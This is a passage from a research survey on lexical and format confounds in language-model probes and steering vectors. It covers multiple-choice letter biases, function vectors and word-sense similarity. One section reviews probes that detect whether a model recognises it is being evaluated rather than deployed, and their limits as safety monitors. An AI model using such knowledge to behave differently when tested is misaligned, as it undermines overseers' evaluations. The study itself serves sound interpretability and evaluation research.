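The same comparison has given quite different results for concepts other than harm. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked whether language models represent how well the evidence supports a medical claim. He collected 20,611 claims from public sources and graded each on a four-level scale from high to very low. He trained probes on the last token of each claim in 22 instruction-tuned models and compared them with a TF-IDF classifier that used words and character sequences.

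*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a study of capability requirements, meaning what an assistant needs to fulfil a request. Each request has three labels, which record whether it needs information from an outside source, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. A classifier has to get all three right. The study used two word-based baselines and a stronger third baseline, a classifier trained on sentence embeddings from the E5 model.

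Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied models' worked solutions to mathematical problems. They used GPT-5 to divide each solution into passages and label each passage with one of eight reasoning operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. They then used probes to predict the operation from the average activation over the passage.

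| Concept and test | Measure | Text only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of clinical evidence | AUROC | 0.789 | 0.695–0.757 |
| Capability requirements, main test | All three labels correct | 83–86% | 92.5–94.8% |
| Capability requirements, misleading wording | All three labels correct | 36–39% | 58–62% |
| Reasoning operations, Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Reasoning operations, Gemma4-31B | AUROC | 0.802 | 0.899 |

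For clinical evidence, word counts were more predictive than any model's activations. Tayebi Arasteh also trained a classifier on the activations together with the text-only baseline's score. On average it scored 0.056 lower than the baseline alone, and it did not improve on the baseline for any of the 22 models. Extra inputs can't make a perfect classifier less accurate, so the drop doesn't prove that the activations held no additional information. The classifier probably did worse because it had to find one useful text score among thousands of noisy activation coordinates.

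A second test avoids that problem. Tayebi Arasteh took pairs of claims with different grades and checked which score ordered them correctly more often. The word score did better by about 8 to 9 percentage points, whether or not the two claims were worded similarly, as measured by the cosine between their TF-IDF vectors. Near-duplicates with different grades would have been the most informative pairs, because word counts can do no better than chance on them. The collection contained almost none, so Tayebi Arasteh could not run this comparison.

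The sources of the claims help explain why the words alone predicted the grade so well. Almost all claims with the lowest grade came from one database of clinical trials, while most claims with the highest grade came from a list of medical practices that later trials had overturned. A classifier that recognised the style of each source could therefore guess the grade. Within a single source, the median AUROC of the probes was only 0.60. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on the third had a median AUROC of 0.52, about chance. The best probe came from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which is easier to explain if the probes detect vocabulary than if they detect medical knowledge.

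Choo and colleagues tested the probes for capability requirements on 220 requests with misleading wording, and the probes still beat the best baseline by about 20 to 24 percentage points. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. The probes' accuracy was 30 to 34 points lower than on the main test, so they seem to rely on wording to some extent, though less than the baselines do.

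Choo and colleagues use a request's literal verbs to decide whether it changes something in the world, so "find a hotel" counts as looking something up even if the user plans to book a room. On the misleading requests that targeted this label, the Llama 3.1 probe was 97% accurate and the best text-only baseline 79%. A probe could achieve this by recognising which words are verbs and what they mean in context, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the consequences of an action. Word counts can't make these distinctions, because they treat "book" the same way whether it is a noun or a verb.

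In the reasoning study, the probes beat the best word-based baseline by 0.041 to 0.097 in AUROC, averaged over the eight operations. As a further check on wording, Jeong and colleagues matched each passage with one that had similar words but a different operation, and another that had dissimilar words but the same operation. They then tested which of the two was more similar to the original passage under the probe. The passage with the same operation was typically more similar for all eight operations, but the uncertainty interval excluded zero for only five, so the evidence is weaker for the other three.

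Jeong and colleagues also tested the probes on passages that contain vocabulary typical of a different operation. The probes still reached AUROCs of 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B. Arithmetic was a harder case because digits reveal it. Among passages with similarly high shares of digits and mathematical symbols, the probes beat chance on all five operations the researchers could test, but by the smallest margin on arithmetic.

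These results don't justify ranking concepts by how lexical they are, because the datasets differ at least as much as the concepts do. The clinical grades largely coincided with the source of the text. For about half of their training requests and most of their main test, Choo and colleagues wrote one request of each class for each scenario, so the scenario's topic couldn't predict the label. A clinical dataset with the same design might give a different result.

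### Overlap between instructions, questionnaires and games

A text-only classifier is less useful when researchers test a direction by steering, because they are measuring a change in behaviour rather than predicting a label. Steering can still appear to work because the extraction texts share words with the test. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to build directions for risk-taking and added them to the activations of four chat models. They measured the effect on two personality questionnaires and two games, one in which a player decides how many cards to turn over and another in which the player decides how far to inflate a balloon.

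Some of the directions came from descriptions of a person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure". These changed questionnaire answers clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. In the 40 combinations that involved a game, they never had a clearly larger effect than random directions. Someone who tested them only on questionnaires could have concluded that they control risk-taking.

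Kocielnik and colleagues point out that the extraction texts and the questionnaire items may share features inside the model even where they share no wording. They compare this to common-method variance in psychology, where two measures agree partly because they use the same method, such as self-ratings. A personality description and a questionnaire item both describe a person, so a direction could carry over from one to the other because of that similarity. Low Jaccard similarity between the two sets would not rule this out.

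Other directions came from instructions for a particular game, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". These had clear effects in 24 of 32 questionnaire combinations and 11 of 16 game combinations. However, the instruction also calls for a large quantity, and a direction for large quantities would increase the number of cards flipped even if it had nothing to do with risk.

The researchers built twelve directions for surface features, including quantities, task wording, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, and subtracted them from each risk direction. The instruction-based risk directions kept 32% of their effect on the games (95% interval 18% to 47%), and most of the loss came from removing the quantity directions. Risk directions based on the model's own choices in the games, without any written description of risk, kept 74%.

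The loss of 68% may overstate the confound. Taking a risk in this game means turning over more cards, so subtracting "large quantity" could also remove part of the intended concept. The figure could also understate the confound, because twelve features can't cover every shortcut, and some of the remaining 32% may come from cues the researchers did not think of.

### Interpreting a tie and a win

A model computes its activations for a text from that text alone, so they can't hold information about the text that it doesn't already contain. When researchers claim that a probe detects something "beyond the words", they mean something beyond what a particular text-only classifier could extract. This affects how to interpret the probe's result, whether it matches that classifier or beats it.

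If the probe and the baseline score the same, the probe's score is not evidence that the direction encodes more than words, but it doesn't prove that the direction encodes only words. When a word appears in a dataset exactly where the concept does, a direction for either one scores equally well. Only texts that contain one without the other can distinguish them, such as the rewritten prompts of Wang and colleagues. Before that experiment, the probes could have been detecting harm, even though their scores were similar to those of naive Bayes.

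A classifier trained on word counts and one trained on activations may have the same score but make different mistakes. If each gets 90 of 100 texts right, they may fail on the same ten texts or on ten different ones. In the second case, the activations contain useful information that the word counts lack. A classifier trained on both can reveal this, as long as it can handle the much larger number of activation coordinates.

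A probe could beat a TF-IDF baseline while still tracking only a family of related words. TF-IDF has weights only for words in its training texts, so if those contain "person" and a test prompt contains "neighbour", the baseline can't use the new word. The language model has learned from a vast amount of text that the two words are related, so their activations are likely to be similar, and a probe trained on one may respond to the other.

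A direction may also reflect topic, since a topic is partly a set of words that occur together. Tsatsos checked which output tokens his direction for unsafe prompts made more likely. In Qwen2.5-14B, they included "anonymous", "sex" and "contraception", which look more like subjects of the unsafe prompts than like harm in general. He treats this check as exploratory and draws no conclusions from it, and in two of the four models the top tokens were fragments with no clear meaning. Still, the lists are consistent with a direction that partly represents topic, even though the probe beat the baseline by a wide margin on XSTest.

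A probe may also beat a TF-IDF baseline because it detects how a sentence is phrased, for example as a question, a polite request or a command with a fixed opening. Single-word TF-IDF ignores word order, so it gives the same numbers to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Adding pairs of neighbouring words recovers a little of the order, but a probe has access to much more of the sentence's structure.

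Beating the E5 classifier of Choo and colleagues leaves fewer alternative explanations for a probe's accuracy than beating word counts does, because the classifier has access to synonyms and topics. But no baseline can be conclusive, since a better text classifier might match the probe. For instance, GPT-5 assigned the labels for reasoning operations by reading the text, so a text-only classifier as capable as GPT-5 could match or beat any probe on them. That result would provide little evidence about whether the model's activations represent the operation.

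## Experiments with fixed wording or forced answers

Researchers can use a constrained task in which the words carry very little information about the label, instead of measuring how much they carry. If both halves of the extraction set contain the same question and the same options, almost every word cancels in the mean difference.

Forced answers also make scoring exact. Someone has to judge how honest or risky a free response is, but if the model can only answer A or B, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives the two letters with and without steering. This comparison also detects shifts too small to change the answer. However, an answer letter can correlate with the concept more closely than any ordinary word would.

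### Building a direction from lettered answers

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, builds directions from 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun runs the model on this question twice, once followed by "(B", the start of the impatient answer, and once followed by "(A", the start of the patient answer. He takes the activation at the letter in each version, subtracts the patient answer's activation from the impatient answer's, and averages the differences over 250 questions. The two versions of each question differ only in the letter, so shared content such as money and waiting cancels out.

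Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors that the two letters add at that position, and $m$ the share of questions on which A is the answer that shows the behaviour. The difference for a single question is $c + (a - b)$ if that answer is A and $c - (a - b)$ if it is B, so the average is

$$v = c + (2m - 1)(a - b)$$

If the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A as often as B, the letters' contributions cancel. If it is labelled A on 60% of questions, a fifth of $a - b$ remains, and if it is always labelled A, all of $a - b$ remains.

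### A direction for "acceptable" that favours option A

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether various behaviours are acceptable, always listing the options as "A. acceptable" and "B. unacceptable". She subtracts the mean activation for unacceptable behaviours from the mean for acceptable ones, reading both just before the answer. On a new question, the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 70%, and steering with this difference raises it to 98%. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities, increase by about 3.

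She then swaps the options but keeps the direction. The model again starts at 70% for "acceptable", which is now B, but steering lowers it to 24%, a drop of 2 in log-odds.

If steering shifts the log-odds by $m_s$ towards the meaning "acceptable" and by $k$ towards the letter A, then $m_s + k = 3$ in the original layout and $m_s - k = -2$ after the swap. So $m_s = 0.5$ and $k = 2.5$, which means five sixths of the original gain came from the shift towards the letter A. The original layout alone cannot separate the two effects, because any values of $m_s$ and $k$ that add up to 3 would give the same result. The calculation assumes that the two effects add and that swapping the options changes neither.

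### Changing the letters while the direction stays fixed

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test on four instruction-tuned models. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The prompt describes the situation, lists "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected" with short definitions, and ends with "Answer:".

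They computed a direction from up to 2,048 pairs of prompts, using the activation at the end of each prompt, about three quarters of the way through the model's layers. Both prompts in a pair have the same setting, behaviour and options, and neither contains an answer. The letters are therefore perfectly balanced in the text, and a text-only baseline could not learn anything from them. The confound comes from the model, whose activations at the end of the prompt may already encode the letter it is about to write, "C" for the chef and "A" for the engineer. The subtraction picks up that difference too.

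Gao and colleagues then kept the direction, its layer and its strength fixed, and assigned the three labels to the letters in every other possible order. They measured two effects of steering. The semantic-label effect is the shift towards the letter that now stands for the target label. The extraction-index effect is the shift towards the letter that stood for the target label when they built the direction. For example, suppose the target label "expected" was C when they built the direction and is now A. Steering should shift the answer towards A if the direction follows the label's meaning, and towards C if it follows the extraction index.

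The table gives both effects, averaged over the models and three pairs of labels. Each number is the change in the target option's log-probability minus the change in the contrasting option's, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length.

| A, B, C stand for | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
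| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the original layout, steering appeared to strongly control the model's judgement of social norms, multiplying the ratio of the two options' probabilities by about 100. After the options were assigned to different letters, most of the effect stayed with the old letters, and under two of the five new orders steering moved the model slightly away from the intended label.

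The models may have misread the unfamiliar assignments, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their unsteered accuracy was only about 47% to 51%, where chance is 33%, so Gao and colleagues repeated a broader version of the analysis on the 309 pairs that models classified correctly under all six orders. The extraction-index effect was still 0.43 larger than the semantic-label effect.

### Separating identifiers from rows

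In those tests, A was always in the top row and C in the bottom, so the direction might have favoured a row rather than a letter. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues combined the six label orders with six row orders and three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 conditions. They count C, Z and 3 as the same extraction index because each comes third in its set.

For example, suppose the direction was built to favour "expected" when "expected" was labelled C and in the bottom row. In the new prompt, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows from top to bottom are Z, X, Y. A direction that follows the meaning favours X, one that follows the extraction index favours Z, and one that follows the row favours Y.

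| Model | Semantic label | Extraction index | Original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

These averages include only combinations of labels and identifiers that the model could decode when asked directly, for example, which identifier means "expected". Across a full set of assignments, each label is paired with each identifier equally often, so a direction that shifted only identifiers would have an average semantic-label effect of zero. Llama's average is close to zero. Qwen is the exception. Its direction followed the meaning more than the identifier, though it also shifted the identifier and the row.

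The extraction-index effect was much weaker with new identifiers. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. In Gemma, it fell from 3.36 to 0.28 and 0.42, respectively. Most of the effect in these two models therefore seems tied to the tokens A, B and C. Gao and colleagues caution that following the extraction index is not evidence that a model represents an abstract "third option".

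### Where the letter signal appears

Which effect was larger depended on the layer. With all directions scaled to the same length, the semantic-label effect was slightly larger than the extraction-index effect at half depth. By 62.5% depth the extraction-index effect was larger, and the difference was greatest at 75%. Testing only the middle layers could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

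The letter confound also depends on where in the prompt the activations come from. When Gao and colleagues took them at the end of the situation, before the model had seen the question or options, the extraction-index effect fell by 98%. The semantic-label effect, already small, also fell, so the earlier position removed nearly all of the letter confound but did not reveal a clean direction for social norms.

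They found the same when they split the direction into two parts. They calculated which small changes to the activation would most raise one letter's score relative to another's, and summarised these changes with 4 to 16 directions per model. The part of the steering direction that lay along these directions made up 15% of its squared length but retained 96% of the extraction-index effect. The other 85% retained 1% of the effect and followed the meaning no better than the whole direction had. This second part may hold information about norms that adding a vector at this position does not reveal.

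### How far the result generalises

Another steering method, which changes the outputs of selected attention heads, gave the same ordering on NormBank in the three models where it had worked in the original layout. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other, Gemma, Llama and Mistral again favoured the extraction index, while Qwen favoured the meaning.

On Social Chemistry 101, where the task is to judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average result was reversed, with a larger semantic-label effect under all five new orders. The dataset may not be the reason, because the directions for three of the four models came from around the middle layers, where the semantic-label effect was also larger for the NormBank directions. The Social Chemistry pairs also combined unrelated actions instead of one behaviour in two situations, so a topic confound could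 look like a response to meaning.

Averaging over letter orders partly solves the problem. Gao and colleagues averaged the directions computed under each of the six orders, so that each label was paired with each letter equally often. With this balanced direction, the average result across models changed from a 0.58 lead for the extraction index to a 0.96 lead for the semantic label. Only Mistral's direction still favoured the index, by 0.17. The gain in the original layout fell from 4.62 to 1.26, as one would expect if much of it had come from the letters. They tested the balanced direction on the same six orders they had used to build it, so its success doesn't show that it would work with an unfamiliar answer format.

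A direction that follows the label when the letters change may still represent only the label's wording. Gao and colleagues made another direction from prompts that contained only a label, such as "Reference classification label: expected", with no situation to judge. When the model had to write out the label instead of a letter, this direction also shifted it strongly towards the target. Changing the letters can therefore show that a direction doesn't mainly represent the letter C, but it can't distinguish a representation of social expectation from one of the word "expected".

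### Why some multiple-choice directions steer badly

Balancing the letters removes their effect from the average difference but not from individual pairs. Suppose $c$ has length 1, $a - b$ has length 3, and the two are at right angles. With balanced letters, the average direction is exactly $c$, but each pair's difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with $c$. If $a - b$ had length 1, the cosine would be 0.71.

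Braun averages this cosine over pairs and calls the result directional agreement. He tests whether it predicts how well a direction steers Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 new questions from the same set. Steering shifted the answer away from the intended behaviour on about a third of questions overall, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set. In sets with higher agreement, steering produced larger shifts toward the intended behaviour and fewer away from it.

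His other predictor, separability, also predicted both outcomes. It is the distance between the two groups' average projections onto the direction, divided by the typical spread within a group. Both relationships are statistically significant, but with 36 sets, a rank correlation of only about 0.33 is enough for that. The contrast between the best and worst sets is clearer. In the six sets that steered best, the pairs' differences pointed in similar directions, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 10% to 23% of questions, depending on how Braun built the direction. In the six that steered worst, the differences were scattered, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about half the questions.

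Braun attributes the poor results to behaviours that no single direction represents well. A strong letter signal could also lower the agreement, as in the example above. Braun also cites Tan and colleagues, who earlier traced part of the unreliability to models preferring particular answer tokens, even with balanced training data. Both explanations could hold, and the correlations alone can't distinguish between them.

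High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering, either. Braun compared seven ways of writing the extraction prompts, some of which add instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. For the same behaviour, directions from different prompt types had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 with each other, yet no type steered clearly better than the rest. When the prompts had instructions and no answer letter, the pair differences agreed much more closely, and ten pairs were usually enough for a stable direction. This is probably because similar instruction wording separates the two halves of every pair. Agreement may therefore predict steering across behaviours when the prompt type stays the same, but it is a poor guide to which prompt type to use.

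### Changing the template around a task

A multiple-choice question with lettered answers has only a few possible outputs, so one of them can easily become part of the direction. Simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite avoid this problem because the correct output changes with every input, though the template could still be a confound.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task without examples, work on prompts with different wording. He computed each vector by subtracting the mean activation over 15 examples the model got wrong from the mean over 15 it got right. He used 12 tasks with eight templates each, in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Templates for opposites included "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". He tried each vector on the other seven templates for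 its task, which gave 56 combinations per task in each model version and 4,032 in total.

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, nine tasks worked well enough to compare. Accuracy averaged 61% on the template that produced the vector and 56% on the others. It barely changed for opposites (73.8% and 74.4%) but fell from 83% to 66% for translation into Spanish. Nadaf also grouped the templates into natural sentences, symbolic expressions, questions and formal statements. In all six models, vectors worked about as well across these styles as within them, which is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on a particular layout.

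Transfer between templates is weaker evidence about what the vectors represent. Every template names or describes the task, so the prompt already gives some indication of what to do. Nadaf found that vectors worked best on tasks where the model was already fairly accurate without them, and concluded that they redirect existing abilities. Since each vector came from correct minus incorrect examples, one that only made correct answers more likely might transfer just as well. Applying the vector for opposites to a prompt that asks for a plural would help show whether the vector represents its task or only favors correct answers. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best over many layers and steering strengths.

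Two common checks were uninformative here. Once Nadaf had accounted for the task, the cosine between vectors from two templates barely predicted whether one template's vector would work on the other's prompts. Decoding the vectors into output tokens mostly gave unrelated fragments, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. A direction may therefore have lexical confounds, or have an effect, even if no related word appears among its decoded tokens.

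### Fixing the text that the model writes

When researchers average activations over a response, the words the model writes are a further confound. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, reduce it by having the model write the same sentence every time. They prompt the model to copy a neutral sentence exactly, such as one about a crowded bus, and add an instruction such as "Think about bread while you write". The comparison prompt lacks that instruction. They discard any trial in which the copy differs too much from the original.

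Kowalski and colleagues compute the direction for bread from separate prompts. They take the last-token activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 99 unrelated words in the same template. They then project the activation at each copied token onto this direction and average over the sentence. Their measure, Engage, is the increase in this average caused by the instruction, divided by how much the average normally varies between sentences. It was 13.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.08 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.83 for GPT-OSS 20B. Small values are weak evidence that the instruction has an effect, because Engage uses the layer with the largest increase and so tends to be positive even when there is no real effect.

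The copied words can't explain the large values, because they are almost the same in both conditions. The word "bread" in the instruction could still explain them, since attention can carry information about it to the activation at "bus" without changing the output. Because the direction came from prompts containing the word, this information would raise the projection just as a thought about bread would.

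An instruction not to think about bread is a useful control because it contains the same word as an instruction to think about it. In one example from Gemma 3 27B, the projection stayed close to the no-instruction level when the model was told not to think about bread, but rose at almost every token when it was told to think about bread. So the word's presence alone is not enough to raise the projection. However, the model may copy the word forward only when told to think about it, and it is debatable whether that counts as thinking about bread. If the instruction described bread without naming it, copying the exact word would be a less likely explanation.

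### What a second test has to change

With a constrained task, researchers can rule out most differences in wording as the source of a direction and measure exactly how steering shifts the permitted answers. But they can't tell whether the direction depends on something they kept the same, such as the letters in a multiple-choice question, the template around a task or the name of the concept in an instruction. They need a second test that changes those features. The layout of a benchmark can be a confound for the same reason.

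A direction can pass one such test and fail another. Gao and colleagues also tested published refusal directions in two Llama 2 chat models. On A/B questions, steering with these directions strongly shifted the models towards the refusing answer. The effect was about as large when the researchers swapped the letters, so the directions were not simply promoting A or B. But steering did not increase refusals when the models answered freely.

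## Experiments that vary the concept and the surface separately

To find out whether a direction tracks a concept or the layout that usually accompanies it, researchers need texts in which the two vary independently. A crossed design includes every combination. For evaluation awareness, it could include prompts from tests and from ordinary users, each with and without the layout of a benchmark.

| | From a test | From a user |
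|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Multiple-choice exam question | User's question rewritten as multiple choice |
| Free-form text | Test item in conversational form | Ordinary chat request |

Many extraction sets contain only exam questions, which come from a test and have benchmark layout, and ordinary chat requests, which do neither. If coming from a test adds a vector $c$ to the activations and benchmark layout adds a vector $g$, the difference between the two groups' mean activations is $v = c + g$.

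Suppose $c$ and $g$ are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. Projected onto $v$ without rescaling, and leaving out the baseline, an ordinary request scores 0 and an exam question scores 1 + 9 = 10, so the natural threshold is 5. The probe would then mistake a user's question in benchmark layout, which scores 9, for a test, and a conversational test item, which scores 1, for a user's request. If the lengths were swapped, it would classify both correctly. Its accuracy on exam questions and ordinary requests would be perfect in either case, so distinguishing the two situations requires testing the other two cells.

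If the dataset has equal numbers of tests and users' questions, each with and without the benchmark layout, then half of each class has that layout. The layout's contribution $g$ therefore cancels in the difference between the class means, leaving $v = c$. This assumes that the layout adds the same vector to tests as to users' questions.

### Benchmark layout and evaluation awareness

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, collected prompts for all four cells and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark tests came from MMLU (knowledge questions), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The ordinary requests were the first user messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. DeepSeek-V3 produced the users' questions in benchmark layout by rewriting ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured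 word problems, skipping those that didn't fit. The conversational tests were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

Benchmark tests had a median length of 248 characters, and ordinary requests had a median of 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark tests into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of requests from each, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova did not match the other two cells by length. The MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts, and the rewritten requests are slightly longer.

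The probes are logistic regressions on the residual stream at the last token. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the layer 24 probes classified as evaluation.

| Probe trained on | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | Ordinary requests | Requests in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

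The probe trained on two cells classified prompts almost entirely by layout, and the result barely changed across layers. Formal language did not cause this, since the probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but left them as free text. Part of the layout effect was hidden at first because some rewrites accidentally included an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

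These numbers are good evidence that the probe depends on layout, but the deviations from the labels may not all be errors. The labels are based on where a prompt came from, which isn't part of the model's input. Few users write out four lettered options, so it is reasonable for a model to represent such a prompt as a test. But the opening line of a MuTual dialogue may contain nothing to indicate that it belongs to a benchmark.

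Crossing layout with context removed the format confound from the repaired probe's training set but left a source confound. Both kinds of user prompt come from ShareGPT, and the rewrites keep the content of the original requests, but none of the test prompts come from there. A probe that detected the topics people ask chatbots about would therefore score just as well as one that detected the absence of a test. Length could also contribute, since test prompts tend to be shorter than user prompts within each layout.

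Devbunova also found that the repaired probe classified all 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, and concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. The result also fits the source explanation. Because these prompts were written to test models, a direction for evaluation in general should flag at least some of them, while a direction for particular datasets or exam-like content need not flag any. Filling each cell from several datasets and testing on datasets absent from training would help separate these possibilities.

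### Later studies of evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same crossed prompts to study how well open models themselves classify prompts as tests or real use. Because the cells are equal in size, a model that judged by layout alone would have an AUROC of 0.5. It would rank benchmark tests above ordinary requests, but also rewritten requests above conversational tests. The best of 32 model runs reached 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on a set of chat transcripts and 0.508 on the crossed prompts, so much of its success on the transcripts probably came from layout.

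Nayan and colleagues also computed difference-in-means directions for ten Gemma models from a separate set of contrasting prompts and applied them to the crossed data. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer and 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over layers. Choosing the best of up to 48 layers by its score on the test data inflates the best-layer figures, and the ShareGPT confound also applies here.

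They cite another experiment as evidence that the internal representation persists when the format changes. They trained a logistic-regression probe on questions about whether a model is under test or deployed, then applied it to altered versions of held-out questions. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. However, the alterations added the same text to every question, such as an instruction to reply in JSON or an opening sentence about an AI undergoing testing, and left the original wording in place with any cues it held. If the added text shifts all scores by a similar amount, the AUROC won't change. The result is evidence that the probe still works when text is added, which is a much weaker property than independence from format.

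The crossed data were more revealing when analyzed with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features. In Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one feature had a mean activation of 12.3 on benchmark tests, 1.7 on requests in benchmark layout, 1.0 on ordinary requests and 0.04 on conversational tests. It would have looked like an evaluation feature if only benchmark tests and ordinary requests had been compared. The other two cells show that it follows neither context nor layout, and it seems to respond to something particular to the original benchmarks. The tokens most associated with it include "Statements".

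In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) controlled the extraction set instead. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in wording that indicates evaluation or deployment, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" against "You are talking to a real user:". They tested the direction on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

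The matched pairs can't have introduced layout into this direction, but the test set is confounded. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length. They think such features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. This is a fair argument about the extraction set, but what separated the test prompts is still unclear, because a direction for words like "evaluator" could also respond to the style or subject of MASK. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so benchmark prompts tended to score as more deployment-like than real conversations. Applying the matched-pair direction to crossed prompts from many sources would combine the strengths of both designs.

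### The same word in different senses

The surface property in a crossed design can also be a single word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compares pairs of sentences whose target words share their form, their meaning, both or neither. For example, "plant" has the same form whether it means a factory or a flower, and "works" is a different form that can also mean a factory.

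| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "plant" (factory), "plant" (factory) | "plant" (factory), "plant" (flower) |
| Different word | "plant" (factory), "works" (factory) | "plant" (factory), "river" |

One study examined individual neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. But a neuron that responds to both factories and vegetation may be responding to the word "plant".

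Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They recorded the neurons in the middle of each MLP at the target word and computed the cosine similarity between the two sentences' activation patterns. If $M$ is the average similarity for a kind of pair, their lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}$$

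Suppose that sharing a word adds $W$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $S$, and the two effects are additive. Then $R_{\mathrm{lex}} = (W - S)/(W + S)$, which is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if word and meaning matter equally, and −1 if only meaning matters. The word's share of the total is $(1 + R_{\mathrm{lex}})/2$.

The word counts for more than the meaning in all nine models. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to 65%. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity is 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. The ratio for that model is 0.45.

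Three details affect how far to trust the exact ratios. Dictionary synonyms are rarely interchangeable, so pairs treated as having the same meaning may differ somewhat, which would make the word look more important than it is. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym. Ait Hou and Hwa report that word and meaning interact by less than 0.04 in every model, which they take as support for adding the effects. But the whole range in LLaMA-2-70B is only about 0.09, so an interaction near 0.04 would matter there.

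They also computed the ratio from token embeddings, before any layer has processed the text, and got values from 0.71 to 0.89. In the models that predict the next word, the ratio rose in the first layer, though only by 0.02 in GPT-2. In later layers it fell well below the embedding value. The networks therefore seem to reduce the initial dominance of word form without removing it.

Similarity between neuron patterns doesn't measure what an activation direction contains. For example, if a word's activation is (10, 1) in one sense and (10, −1) in another, the two have a cosine of 0.98, but their difference is (0, 2), which separates the senses perfectly. The large common part may come from the word, but subtraction removes it. So a ratio of 0.45 doesn't mean that a direction from these models is mostly lexical. It suggests that a word's vector can be long compared with a difference in meaning,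 which makes an imbalance of words between the two halves of an extraction set more damaging.

The same distinction appears in a test of word-sense recognition that used real activations. In GPT-2, a classifier that used the neurons most sensitive to sense was 89.8% accurate, and one that used neurons Ait Hou and Hwa call "sense-blind" was still 83.6% accurate. Neurons that barely distinguish two senses individually can do so together, and a direction adds up such small differences. The measurements come from MLP neurons rather than the residual stream, and none of the nine models tested is instruction-tuned.

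### Reversing what usually goes with truth

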